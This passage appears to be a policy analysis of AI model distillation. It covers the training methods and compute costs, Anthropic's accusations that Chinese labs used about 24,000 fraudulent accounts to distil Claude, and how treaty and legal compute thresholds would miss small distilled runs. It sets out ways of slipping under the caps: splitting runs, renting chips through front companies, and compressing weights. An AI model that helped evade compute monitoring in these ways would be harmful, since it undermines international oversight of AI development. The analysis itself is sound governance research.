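Sarvam-M and K2-Think were both trained partly on answers from stronger foreign models. This is distillation, the method behind State B's small model. It needs only the stronger model's outputs, so it also works with closed models.

### Learning from probabilities and from text

A language model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary and uses these probabilities to pick the next token. After "The capital of Australia is", a model might give Canberra 90%, Sydney 9% and Melbourne 1%. In the original form of distillation, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues introduced in 2015, a student model learns to match all of a teacher model's probabilities. A single example then teaches the student that Canberra is right and that Sydney is a more plausible mistake than Melbourne.

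Small probabilities have little effect on training, so Hinton's method, which *Lossless Anti-Distillation Sampling* (2026) summarises, first softens them with a "temperature" T:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

Here zᵢ is the score for token i and pᵢ is its probability. At T = 1 the formula gives the ordinary probabilities. At T = 2 the three cities get about 70%, 22% and 7%, so the student learns more from how the teacher ranks the wrong answers.

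Anyone who holds the teacher's weights can read off its probabilities. Companies that sell access to closed models generally return only text, as *EvoOPD* (2026) points out, so the student would see "Canberra" and nothing about Sydney. The usual method in that case is ordinary supervised fine-tuning on the teacher's text. *SODA* (2026) gives the quantity that training tries to reduce:

loss = −average of log q(y | x)

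Here x is the prompt, y is the teacher's response and q(y | x) is the probability the student assigns to that response. If the student gives "Canberra" a probability of 20%, that token adds 1.6 to the loss. After training raises the probability to 90%, the token adds only 0.1.

Some researchers call only the first method distillation. In *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* (2026), Nathan Lambert, who worked on the open model Olmo 3, prefers the term "synthetic data" for the second. But the political argument about distillation is almost entirely about text, because customers of a closed model receive only text.

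A student model trained only on a teacher's finished answers gets no practice in recovering from its own mistakes. In on-policy distillation, the student generates its own attempts and the teacher gives feedback on them. Developers can score every token of an attempt if they have access to the teacher's probabilities, and if they can only get text, they can still have the teacher explain what went wrong.

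A student model can learn a good deal from a teacher without seeing its output probabilities. *Communicative On-Policy Distillation* (2026) tested small agents that could consult a teacher during training but not during the final test. These agents succeeded on 59.8% of tasks on average, compared with 55.4% for agents that imitated the teacher's advice and 52.1% for agents that learned only from their own unaided successes. The agents that consulted the teacher also improved by 4 to 10 points on two outside programming benchmarks.

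### Four uses of a teacher

In February 2026 the American developer Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of distilling its Claude models. Its report, *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), describes four uses of a teacher model.

| Use | What the teacher supplies | Training stage |
|---|---|---|
| Answers | finished responses to imitate | mid-training and supervised fine-tuning |
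| Reasoning traces | the working that leads to an answer | mid-training and supervised fine-tuning |
| Grading | marks for the student's own attempts | reinforcement learning, or choosing data for fine-tuning |
| Task generation | new problems to practise on | reinforcement learning, or prompts for fine-tuning |

Mid-training continues pre-training on a smaller amount of carefully chosen text.

A model usually learns more from reasoning traces than from bare answers. *The Distillation Game* (2026) describes an experiment in which a Llama model with 3 billion parameters initially solved 0.8% of the school mathematics problems in GSM8K. Training on questions and final answers raised this to 3.4%, while training on traces from GPT, Claude or Gemini raised it to 52–55%. The near-zero starting score suggests that the model often failed to answer in the expected form, so it may have learned less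 mathematics than the gains imply. On the harder MATH problems, the model scored 11% after training on answers alone and 12–16% after training on traces.

Developers of closed models have a reason to hide these reasoning traces. OpenAI does not show them by default, and Google stopped showing Gemini's. Hiding them protects the models only partly, because the Llama student also improved when it trained on summaries of the reasoning.

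When no program can check an answer, as with an essay or a research plan, the teacher model can grade the student's attempts against a list of criteria during reinforcement learning. Anthropic says DeepSeek used Claude in this way. In *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives*, Lambert doubts that this helped much, because such graders are unreliable and the strongest models are too expensive to use at that scale.

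Task generation takes little text from the teacher, but the student can reuse each problem many times. When DeepSeek trained R1-Zero, an experimental relative of R1, it went through the problems 1.6 times and had the model make 16 attempts each time, so each problem produced about 26 attempts to learn from. Counting the tokens taken from a teacher would greatly understate the value of good problems.

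A model can also learn from another by accident. A later version of *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), by the Chinese company DeepSeek, says that the base model was pre-trained on ordinary web pages and e-books. Some of those pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. DeepSeek says it did not include these answers intentionally. If a state trains a model on recent web pages, that model will probably inherit something from foreign models in the same way.

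### The cost of State B's model

State B's student has 32 billion parameters. If its engineers train it on 4 billion tokens of a teacher's text, the usual approximation gives

6 × 32 billion × 4 billion ≈ 7.7×10^20 FLOP.

Sixteen H100s would finish in about 13 hours at peak speed, or 27 hours at half speed, which is more realistic. They also have enough memory. Training every weight typically takes about 16 bytes per parameter, or 512 GB for this model, and the 16 chips have 1,280 GB.

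The figure of 4 billion tokens comes from DeepSeek, which used R1 to teach six smaller models. Its dataset had 804,745 examples with an average length of 5,355 tokens, or 4.3 billion tokens. DeepSeek trained on the data two or three times, so a similar run would take State B two or three times as much training compute as a single pass. The last row of the table uses 100 billion tokens, Epoch AI's estimate of how much text the Chinese company MiniMax may have obtained from Claude.

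| Training text | FLOP | Time on 16 H100s at half speed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion tokens, one pass | 7.7×10^20 | 27 hours |
| 4.3 billion tokens, two to three passes | 1.7–2.5×10^21 | 2.4 to 3.6 days |
| 100 billion tokens, one pass | 1.9×10^22 | 28 days |

Only the last run exceeds 10^22 FLOP, the threshold at which the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would begin monitoring training. None of the runs needs more than 16 H100s, so the draft's rule for clusters would not apply to any of them. To reach the draft's limit of 10^23 FLOP for post-training, State B would have to train on about 520 billion tokens.

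Buying the teacher's text would probably cost more than training on it. At Kimi K3's price of $15 per million output tokens, 4.3 billion tokens cost about $65,000 and 100 billion cost $1.5 million. Renting chips to train on them, at $2 per hour each, would cost less than $3,000 for the smaller set and about $22,000 for the larger. State B could save money by running an open-weight teacher itself. DeepSeek needed 5,000 chip-hours, which it values at $10,000, to make its dataset.

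Even then, generating the text took roughly four to five times as many chip-hours as State B would need to train on it. If a foreign company runs the teacher, it generates the text on its own chips. The totals above also leave out the pre-training of the teacher and of the model that State B started from.

### What the student keeps

DeepSeek's six smaller models show how the result of distillation depends on the size of the student. DeepSeek trained all six on the same dataset, but four started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models and two from Meta's Llama models. The scores, in per cent, are from the first version of the paper *DeepSeek-R1* (2025).

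| Model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, the teacher | 79.8 | 97.3 | 71.5 |
| Llama student, 70 billion parameters | 70.0 | 94.5 | 65.2 |
| Qwen student, 32 billion | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 |
| Qwen student, 14 billion | 69.7 | 93.9 | 59.1 |
| Llama student, 8 billion | 50.4 | 89.1 | 49.0 |
| Qwen student, 7 billion | 55.5 | 92.8 | 49.1 |
| Qwen student, 1.5 billion | 28.9 | 83.9 | 33.8 |

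The 32-billion-parameter student comes within 8 points of its teacher on AIME 2024 and within 3 on MATH-500, but is more than 9 points behind on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions. The smallest student scores 84% on MATH-500 but only 34% on GPQA Diamond, where guessing among the four options would give 25%.

The mathematics scores overstate how capable the small students are. The two smallest Qwen students started from versions that Alibaba had already specialised in mathematics, and the Qwen2.5 family had probably memorised some of the MATH-500 questions. DeepSeek published the students' scores only for mathematics, science and programming, so the table doesn't measure how much general knowledge they kept. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher had the same broad range of abilities.

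A student model's performance depends on more than its size. The 70-billion-parameter Llama student is more than twice as large as the best Qwen student but scores slightly lower on the AIME. The amount of training text also seems to matter. Bespoke Labs' *Bespoke-Stratos* describes a 7-billion-parameter model that was trained on only 17,000 examples and scored 20% on AIME 2024, up from 10% before training. DeepSeek's student of the same size scored 43% in the same comparison, but it started from a different model, so the amount of text explains only part of the difference. DeepSeek itself reported 55.5% for that student, and results on a 30-question test can vary a lot between testers.

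According to Epoch AI, the student models learned from R1's full probabilities. But DeepSeek describes supervised fine-tuning on text, without reinforcement learning, so a state that receives only text should be able to achieve these results.

DeepSeek also tried to teach the 32-billion-parameter Qwen model without a teacher, through more than 10,000 steps of reinforcement learning.

| Training of the same base model | AIME 2024 | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
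|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning alone | 47.0 | 91.6 | 55.0 | 40.2 |
| Distillation alone | 72.6 | 94.3 | 62.1 | 57.2 |

Each reinforcement learning step used 512 attempts. If they averaged 8,000 tokens, the training took about 10^22 FLOP, at least four times as much as distillation. It also gave worse results on every test. DeepSeek concluded that distillation is more efficient for small models, but that going beyond the best existing models may still require stronger base models and more reinforcement learning. It also found that reinforcement learning improved the distilled students further, but did not publish those scores.

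### Anthropic's accusation and the replies

In February 2026, Anthropic accused DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Anthropic does not sell access to Claude in China, and it says the three companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. They had more than 16 million exchanges with Claude by Anthropic's count, almost four-fifths of them by MiniMax.

| Company | Exchanges | What Anthropic says it wanted |
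|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 | reasoning, grading, and acceptable answers to politically sensitive questions |
| Moonshot AI | over 3.4 million | agents, programming, data analysis, computer use and vision |
| MiniMax | over 13 million | programming agents and the use of software tools |

Anthropic noticed MiniMax's distillation campaign before MiniMax released the model it was training. MiniMax redirected nearly half of its requests to a new Claude model within 24 hours of that model's release. This suggests that MiniMax wanted to distil the strongest model available, but it doesn't show how much MiniMax's own model improved.

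Anthropic has a commercial interest in the accusation. It competes with all three companies, and it used the report to argue for restrictions on chip exports to China, which it already supported. Most of the evidence linking the accounts to the companies comes from Anthropic's own records. Anthropic's head of threat research told Bloomberg that the company also uses distillation to improve its own models, according to *Kimi被指找Claude代答，中國AI自主能力受質疑* (Lin, 2026). Anthropic objects to unauthorised distillation by competitors.

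None of the three companies appears to have answered the February report publicly, but later accusations did draw replies. In July, the White House official Michael Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5 to build Kimi K3 (Chow, 2026, *Trump tech official accuses China's Moonshot AI of stealing from Anthropic*). Randy Xia, a Moonshot employee, replied that Fable 5 had come out on 1 July and K3 on 15 July, and joked that training a frontier model in 15 days would be a Guinness record (Wallstreetcn, *白宫高官指控Kimi"偷师"Anthropic，Kimi员工回怼*).

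Xia's dates may understate the time between the releases of Fable 5 and K3. According to scaling01, Fable 5 reached the public in early June, about five weeks before K3. That is still too short to pre-train a model of K3's size, but long enough to fine-tune an existing base model. Lambert thinks Fable 5 probably had no effect on K3. Older Claude models could still have served as teachers, and Xia's reply does not address them.

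China's Commerce Ministry also rejected the accusations, saying that they lacked evidence and that many American companies had distilled Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, translated by CSET).

Anthropic made larger claims in September. It counted more than 23 million exchanges by Moonshot between May and July, and 12.1 million by DeepSeek in 14 days of July, according to JRJ's *偷把用户请求转接Claude？* (2026). But it also accused both companies of passing some of their customers' questions to Claude and presenting the answers as their own. Such exchanges are not necessarily used for training, though Lin reports that, according to Anthropic, Moonshot kept at least some of them as training data. Moonshot declined to comment to Bloomberg, and DeepSeek did not respond to a request sent outside office hours. Later that month, OpenAI also accused Moonshot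 of distillation, according to Ruberry's *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (2026).

### How much distillation helps

The number of exchanges gives only a rough idea of how much the companies could have learned. Lambert estimates that MiniMax and Moonshot obtained 150 to 400 billion tokens between them, assuming each exchange contained 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. Olmo 3's supervised fine-tuning used about 20 billion, and Lambert considers ten times that amount reasonable, so the two companies' tokens would be enough to improve a model meaningfully. Lambert thinks DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges were too few to have much effect on its next large model.

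Anthropic considers distillation more important than Lambert does. In a July 2026 statement on open-weight models, Anthropic said that distillation cannot make Chinese models equal to American ones, but can bring them within a few months of the American frontier. The measured lag of about four to eight months is compatible with this, but we cannot infer from it how long the lag would be without distillation. If it would be two years, Anthropic is right about the importance of distillation, but if it would be only a month or two longer than it is now, Chinese companies are close to the frontier mainly for other reasons.

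Distillation reduces the computation needed for a broad range of abilities several-fold, but Epoch AI doubts that the saving reaches tenfold. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computation as MiniMax and Z.ai combined. If a company had a tenth of its rival's computation and used each unit four times as efficiently, it would still have the equivalent of only 40% of its rival's computation.

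The evidence for a several-fold saving is thin, as Epoch admits. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as many tokens, but distillation was only one part of its training. OpenAI's "mini" models probably have several times fewer parameters than the models they learned from. Human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time, although the mini models do much worse on some benchmarks, especially those that test knowledge. These comparisons measure tokens or parameters, neither of which converts neatly into computation.

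Distillation also cuts a company's total spending by a smaller percentage than it cuts the cost of any one training run. MiniMax and Z.ai both use much more computation for experiments than for their final runs. A company that trains on a teacher model's text still has to find out which training methods work.

Lambert argues that distillation is becoming less important because developers now do far more reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning. In reinforcement learning, the model must learn from its own attempts, so text from Claude can't replace them, and generating them takes most of the computation. Beren makes the stronger claim that the major gains in capability come from reinforcement learning.

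Lambert has found that even in supervised fine-tuning, the strongest model is often not the best teacher. Training on a particular teacher's outputs sometimes makes a student worse, and a smaller teacher can work better. One possible reason, according to *Teaching Agents in their Own Style* (2026), is that the student may assign a low probability to the teacher's text. If weaker open models can be equally good teachers, losing access to Claude would matter less. Lambert still expects distillation to help a lot when a developer enters a field where American models are far ahead, such as research-level physics.

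DeepSeek's experiments suggest that both sides are partly right, depending on the size of the model. Reinforcement learning without a teacher's worked solutions raised the score of R1-Zero, which has 671 billion parameters, from 15.6% to 77.9% on AIME 2024. The 32-billion-parameter model reached only 47% with this method, compared with 72.6% through distillation. A large base model can apparently learn to reason well through reinforcement learning alone, while a small one benefits much more from distillation. The comparison is imperfect because R1-Zero's pre-training text included some OpenAI answers.

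A controlled experiment could settle much of the dispute. Researchers would fine-tune one copy of a large base model on a closed model's text and another copy on text from human experts or from the base model itself. They would then give both copies the same amount of reinforcement learning and the same private tests across many fields. Comparing the final scores would show whether any advantage from the closed model's text survives reinforcement learning. The agent experiment described earlier was similar and found an advantage of 7.7 points over learning from unaided successes, but its models were small and its tasks narrow.

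The accused companies could answer the question more directly from their training records, which would show how much of a teacher's text each model used and at which stage. Without those records, outsiders could watch what happens if American developers cut off access. Interconnected, a newsletter whose author visited the three accused companies, expects only a temporary setback. It argues that those companies distil because they are short of good training data, while developers inside large firms such as Alibaba and ByteDance can use data from their other businesses. If distillation matters as much as Anthropic believes, the accused companies should fall further behind the frontier and lose ground to Alibaba and ByteDance, whereas a brief setback would support Lambert and Interconnected.

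### A state without a laboratory

Unlike most states, Moonshot and DeepSeek already have large base models, clusters, and researchers who know how to choose prompts, discard bad answers and run reinforcement learning. Distillation gives them the one thing they lack, good data in certain fields. A state without chips or research staff would have the foreign model's outputs but little of what it needs to train on them.

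Chips are easier to get than prompts. State B could rent 16 H100s for $32 an hour, but Lambert says finding prompts is now often the hardest part of making a fine-tuning dataset, especially when the same prompts must later be used for reinforcement learning. A state could download a ready-made dataset, but everyone else could use the same one.

If the teacher is an open-weight model, the student will usually be worse than the model the state could have downloaded. Its main benefit is being easier to run. At 8-bit precision, State B's student fits on one H100, while DeepSeek-R1 needs nine. The saving in computation is much smaller, because R1 uses only 37 billion of its parameters for each token, compared with the student's 32 billion.

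To get beyond the public baseline, a state would need a closed model as the teacher and a student already near the baseline. Training all of Kimi K3's weights on 100 billion tokens of the teacher's output, for example, would take about 6×10^22 FLOP and would need roughly 560 H100s to fit in memory. Those chips could finish in under three days at half their peak speed, for about $70,000 in rent. The tokens would cost at least $1.5 million if the teacher's price per token were no lower than K3's. Many governments could afford that, but few have a team that could improve on Moonshot's post-training, and a poor attempt could make K3 worse.

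A state that only wants to use a frontier model can pay for access. If it fears losing that access, downloading K3 would protect it as well as distillation would, probably with a better model and without any training.

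## What compute and chip counts record, and what they miss

A treaty body could use three input indicators: the computation used in training, the number of chips in a country, and the size of its largest cluster. These suit State D much better than State A, which trains nothing, or State B, which can train its model in 27 hours on 16 chips. The table applies each indicator to the four invented states, assuming that State C owns no AI chips and that State D's training run took 70 days.

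| | State A | State B | State C | State D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training computation at home | 0 | 7.7×10^20 FLOP | 0 | 3×10^25 FLOP |
| H100s in the country | 64 | 16 | 0 | 10,000 |
| H100s in the largest cluster | 64 | 16 | 0 | 10,000 |
| ECI points below the frontier | 8 | many more | 4 | 15 |

State C has the best model of the four, and it comes last or joint last on all three indicators.

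### Counting operations and chips

A threshold for training computation misses everything State A does with its hardware, because State A uses it only for inference. Its chips can perform 10^24 operations in a year, 1,300 times as many as State B's training run took. Scher and colleagues deliberately left inference largely unrestricted. They judged that the models of August 2025 were not capable enough for running them to speed up the creation of superintelligence much, and that controls on inference would be more invasive. They also concede that a treaty would need such controls if someone had already trained a model that could cause a catastrophe through inference. Open models have improved a good deal since they wrote that.

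Chips are easier to count than operations if inspectors know where to look. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, satellites reliably find data centres that draw more than 10 megawatts, or about 10,000 H100-equivalents. State D's cluster is at that limit. At the same ratio, State A's chips draw 64 kilowatts and State B's draw 16, loads that an ordinary office building could supply.

Sales records account for more chips than satellite imagery does. Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that owned them and attributed another 1.1 million to China. Some of the remaining chips, nearly 3.4 million, belong to smaller known companies, and the rest have owners nobody has identified. Together, these remaining chips would be enough for more than 50,000 clusters the size of State A's.

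Even a perfect chip count would not distinguish a state that trains models from one that runs them, but the connections between chips might. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than inference, so Scher and colleagues suggest that slow cables could in effect restrict a cluster to inference. This would work against State D, but it would also slow State A's model, as ordinary Ethernet did in Hyperstack's demonstration.

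### The ledger behind State B's model

Suppose State B started from Alibaba's Qwen2.5-32B and used DeepSeek-R1 as the teacher, as DeepSeek did for its own 32-billion-parameter student. Alibaba trained the Qwen2.5 family on up to 18 trillion tokens, so pre-training the base model took about

6 × 32 billion × 18 trillion ≈ 3.5×10^24 FLOP.

To write 4 billion tokens, at two operations per active parameter, R1 needed about

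2 × 37 billion × 4 billion ≈ 3×10^20 FLOP.

Adding the estimate for R1's own training gives a ledger of all the computation behind State B's model.

| Work | Done by | FLOP | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the student | State B | 7.7×10^20 | 0.01% |
| Generating the training text | whoever runs the teacher | 3×10^20 | 0.004% |
| Pre-training the base model | Alibaba | 3.5×10^24 | 46% |
| Training the teacher | DeepSeek | 4×10^24 | 54% |
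| Total | | 7.5×10^24 | 100% |

State B did about 1/10,000 of the work. If it went through the data three times, as DeepSeek sometimes did, its share would still be only 1/3,000.

The figure in the second row depends heavily on the counting method. At half of peak speed, the 5,000 chip-hours that DeepSeek needed for its dataset would amount to 9×10^21 FLOP, thirty times the figure in the table. The estimates differ because chips generating text run far below peak speed, as much of their time goes to moving weights out of memory, and because DeepSeek discarded many of the answers. An inspector who had only the chip-hours would conclude that making the data took more computation than training the student on it, when by the formula it took less than half as much.

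Counting inherited compute would put the four states in a more sensible order. Suppose States A and C both started from Kimi K3, and Moonshot trained K3 on 30 trillion tokens (a guess). Training K3 would then have taken about 1.9×10^25 FLOP. The totals would be 3.9×10^25 FLOP for State C, 3×10^25 for State D, 1.9×10^25 for State A and 7.5×10^24 for State B. Only A and D would be in the wrong order, because State D got less out of its compute than Moonshot did.

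### A cap on changing models that already exist

Scher and colleagues had to deal with inherited compute because developers had already trained and released many models above their limit. They count 50 to 100 models trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Many of these are open-weight, so a treaty could not stop people from using them, but Scher and colleagues think it could stop anyone from making large changes to them. They therefore set a separate post-training limit of 10^23 FLOP, which does not count the compute used to train the original model.

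State B's run is 130 times smaller than that cap and 13 times smaller than the reporting threshold of 10^22 FLOP, so State B could repeat it a dozen times without reporting anything. Qatar's adaptation of Gemma exceeded that threshold, so Qatar would have to hand over its training code, give supervised access to its data, and get written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the data centre. State C's run is 200 times the cap, so the draft would prohibit it.

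Missing State B is at most a minor flaw in a treaty against superintelligence, since a student model that is weaker than its teacher does not advance the frontier. But a treaty that used these thresholds to sort states would wrongly put State B in the same tier as a state with no AI developers. Such a treaty would also need to specify whether the compute from successive runs on the same weights is added together. If it weren't, State C could divide its training into a few hundred runs, each just below the cap.

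### The cluster limit and a server for Kimi K3

The draft's rule on clusters covers State A better. It applies to any set of connected chips with more computing capacity than 16 H100s or more than their combined 1,280 GB of memory. The published file for K3 is 1.56 TB, so any cluster that can hold the model in its chips' memory exceeds the limit, whatever chips the state buys.

The smallest practical server for K3 has eight B300s with 288 GB each. Their combined 2,304 GB is 1.8 times the memory limit. On speed alone, the server would only just qualify, at about 18 H100-equivalents by Nvidia's figures for 16-bit arithmetic. State A could not avoid the rule by putting half its chips in another building, because chips that work together over a network count as one cluster.

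This result is partly an accident. Scher and colleagues added the memory limit to prevent developers from spreading a prohibited training run over many small clusters. They chose 16 chips mainly to fit their training thresholds. 16 H100s running 8-bit arithmetic at half their peak speed reach 10^22 FLOP in 7.3 days but need two years to reach 10^24. A lower number would have covered clusters that are too hard to find.

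A state could still stay well below the limit with a somewhat worse model such as DeepSeek-R1, which takes up 671 GB. It could also compress K3 to three bits per weight, or about 1.05 TB, and lose some accuracy. Or it could keep part of the model in the server's ordinary memory, which the draft does not count, and get slower answers.

State A could keep using K3, but it would have to register its chips, keep them in a declared facility and let inspectors monitor them. A weather service with 64 H100s and no language model would have the same duties. A treaty body could use the cluster rule to find owners of hardware, but it would still have to ask State A what it runs.

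### Laws that count other people's computation

Legislators have tried to count inherited compute when regulating companies. The most detailed attempt is the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), which explain how it intends to apply the EU's AI Act. The guidelines are not binding, but companies that sell in the EU have good reason to follow them.

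To decide whether a model is above the Act's threshold of 10^25 FLOP, a company adds up the computation that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes the computation used to produce any existing weights it started from and to generate any synthetic training data that the public can't access, even examples it later discarded. The company may leave out the computation used to train a teacher model for distillation, run failed experiments, or generate synthetic data that is public.

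For State B, this gives 3.5×10^24 FLOP, almost all of it from Alibaba's pre-training. That is 4,500 times the figure under the draft by Scher and colleagues, but only a third of the EU threshold. According to *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), a law firm's summary from Technology's Legal Edge, a distilled model's total also includes the teacher model's computation. The Commission's annex contradicts this, at least for the computation used to train the teacher.

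The guidelines have a separate rule for who is responsible for a modified model. Someone who modifies a model normally becomes its provider, with a provider's legal duties, only if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used in the original training. State B's modification would need about 1.2×10^24 FLOP to reach that threshold, more than a thousand times what it uses. The European Commission acknowledges that few modifications currently qualify and says the rule is mainly meant for the future.

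State C would probably qualify. Its 2×10^25 FLOP is more than a third of K3's computation unless K3 used more than 6×10^25 FLOP, which would mean pre-training on almost 100 trillion tokens. If State C could neither find out nor estimate K3's figure, the limit would be a third of 10^25 FLOP if K3 counted as a model with systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it did not. These are about the lowest limits the rule can produce, so a modifier gains no advantage from not knowing the original model's figure.

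The method of counting could determine whether Qatar's adaptation of Gemma 3 exceeds its limit. If Qatar did not know how much compute Google had used for Gemma 3, the limit would be 3.3×10^22 FLOP. The adaptation used 2.7×10^22 FLOP by the usual approximation, which is under the limit, but 1.3×10^23 FLOP when estimated from chip-hours, which is over it. Qatar could, however, subtract any experiments that only taught its engineers something.

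American legislators have mostly set higher thresholds. New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature first passed it in 2025, covered models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP at a cost of over $100 million. It also covered any model distilled from one of these if the distilled model's compute cost more than $5 million. An amendment in March 2026 removed the distillation clause.

The clause would not have applied to State B anyway. A single pass over its training data costs less than $1,000, and R1 would not have counted as a teacher because its training took far less than 10^26 FLOP. At $2 per H100-hour, $5 million buys about 4.5×10^24 FLOP, which is more than all of R1's training used. Even training K3 on 100 billion tokens from a closed model would have cost about $70,000 for the chips, far below the limit.

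The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill drafted by Republican congressman Jay Obernolte, also sets its threshold at 10^26 FLOP. The total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning that the developer applies to a "preceding foundation model". This wording does not make clear whether a developer who starts from somebody else's model must count the compute from the original run. The bill's definitions do not include distillation. Under either reading, States B and C would be below the threshold.

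| Rule | Computation or cost counted for State B | Threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues, reporting | 7.7×10^20 FLOP | 10^22 FLOP |
| EU, systemic risk | 3.5×10^24 FLOP | 10^25 FLOP |
| EU, responsibility for a modified model | 1.1×10^21 FLOP | 1.2×10^24 FLOP |
| RAISE Act, distillation clause before March 2026 | under $1,000 | $5 million |
| FRONTIER Act, if the base model counts | 3.5×10^24 FLOP | 10^26 FLOP |

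None of these rules applies to State B. Its entire ledger, with the teacher included, would not reach the EU's threshold either.

### The trouble with inheritance

Counting inherited compute means counting the same work many times. If 100 states downloaded K3, each would be credited with Moonshot's entire training run. This does no harm if the treaty body only compares each state with a threshold and never adds the states together. Double counting within a single ledger is worse. If an engineer used R1 to teach a fresh copy of DeepSeek-V3, the base model from which DeepSeek made R1, V3's pre-training would appear twice, once for the student and once for the teacher.

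Outsiders also rarely know how much compute went into a closed teacher model, because AI companies usually keep the figures secret from competitors. The European Commission expects estimates of training compute to be accurate to within 30%, but outsiders' guesses can be badly wrong. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that public estimates for Claude models had typically been too high. Using those estimates would have credited a state that had distilled Claude with too much compute.

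It is also unclear how much of a teacher model's training compute should count towards its student. State B took 4 billion tokens from R1, but its ledger would list the same 4×10^24 FLOP if it had taken one page of text. A treaty could scale the amount counted by the number of tokens, but a few good practice problems can improve a student more than many finished answers. No formula for this seems likely to hold up in a dispute between two governments.

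Developers have published many thousands of fine-tuned versions of popular open models, most of them made with very little computation. If the computation used to train the base model counted towards each version's total, a regulator of companies would have to supervise a large number of hobbyists. The EU's one-third rule avoids this. The problem is smaller for a treaty on states, which needs only the highest figure for each state.

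For State A, inherited compute only identifies which model it downloaded. A treaty body that knew State A was running K3 could look up K3's test results. K3's training compute would be a less accurate guide to what State A can do, and Moonshot might not disclose it.

### Whose compute is rented compute?

The first table shows State C with no chips and no training at home because it counts State C's training run under the country where the chips are. If a company from another country owns the data centre used for the run, a treaty could count the run for the host, for the owner's home state or for State C as the customer.

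Counting the computation for the host is simplest, because inspectors can visit the building. But the host might move into a stricter tier because of a model it never receives, while State C stays in the bottom tier. A small country with cheap electricity would then have a reason to turn foreign customers away. Counting by ownership would often assign the computation to the United States, which would be in the top tier anyway.

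State C is the better choice if the tiers are meant to reflect what a state can do, because it ends up with the weights. A European Commission footnote about customers who fine-tune a model on its developer's servers similarly suggests that control over the weights may be an important factor in deciding who has modified the model.

The difficulty is identifying the customer. Of the eight treaty proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compared, only those by Al Ramiah and colleagues and by Miotti and colleagues would make compute providers check their customers' identities. Existing American state laws would not help much either. *Toward a Federal Framework*, by the Washington think tank CSIS, notes that the RAISE Act and California's SB 53 place duties only on developers. An earlier Californian bill, SB 1047, would have covered compute providers too, but it failed.

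State C could not easily hide the training run. Renting 10,000 H100s for 47 days would cost about $23 million at $2 per chip per hour, and the provider would notice a customer of that size. The chips have to exchange data constantly, so State C couldn't split the run among thousands of small accounts, as Anthropic says the companies distilling Claude did with their requests. But the provider might not realize that its customer was a front company for a government.

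Under the treaty drafted by Scher and colleagues, each party must refrain from prohibited training and prevent anyone in its jurisdiction from doing it, so the host state and the customer's state can both be at fault. Restricted research is treated similarly. For example, if a company in one country has an employee in a second who operates chips in a third, they want all three states to be responsible. States outside the treaty could still rent chips in member states, but inspectors would monitor the work. Scher and colleagues mention a ban on such rentals as a possible further step.

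Overlapping responsibility works for a prohibition, where it does not matter if two states have to stop the same run, but it works less well for tiers, because one run could move three states into a higher tier. A tiered treaty could count the run only for the customer and require the host and the owner to report it too. If State C declared nothing while a host reported selling 11 million chip-hours to a company with no known business, the treaty body would at least know whom to ask.

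### Thresholds that lose their meaning

All these figures become less informative as developers find better training methods. Scher and colleagues use an older estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) places models and benchmarks from different years on a single scale and estimates a factor of about six. If the factor is g, a model that takes C operations to train today can be matched in t years with C / g^t operations.

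The table applies this to DeepSeek-R1, released in January 2025. The times are for State A's 64 H100s running at half of peak speed.

| Years after R1 | FLOP at threefold gains | Time for State A | FLOP at sixfold gains | Time for State A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4×10^24 | 4 years | 4×10^24 | 4 years |
| 1 | 1.3×10^24 | 16 months | 6.7×10^23 | 8 months |
| 2 | 4.4×10^23 | 5 months | 1.1×10^23 | 6 weeks |
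| 3 | 1.5×10^23 | 8 weeks | 1.9×10^22 | 1 week |

On these figures, the 10^24 FLOP limit in the draft by Scher and colleagues would no longer prevent the training of a model as good as R1 after one or two years. To give the same protection, the cluster limit would have to shrink at the same rate, from 16 chips to about five after a year of threefold gains and about two after another. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous, so they also want to restrict research into more efficient training. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that finding hidden chips will be the first part of enforcement to fail as the computation needed falls.

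The later rows are probably too pessimistic. Davidson (2026) explains in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that many improvements help large training runs much more than small ones. In his invented example, a mixture-of-experts design makes a run of 10^20 FLOP only 1.1 times as efficient but a run of 10^25 FLOP four times as efficient. A state with 64 chips might therefore gain less than the average rate implies. The savings also depend on which model is being matched, and can be unusually large if its developer used a lot of computation to make up for poor methods. Some of the apparent gain may come from training on text generated by stronger models, in which case part of the computation has moved to those models.

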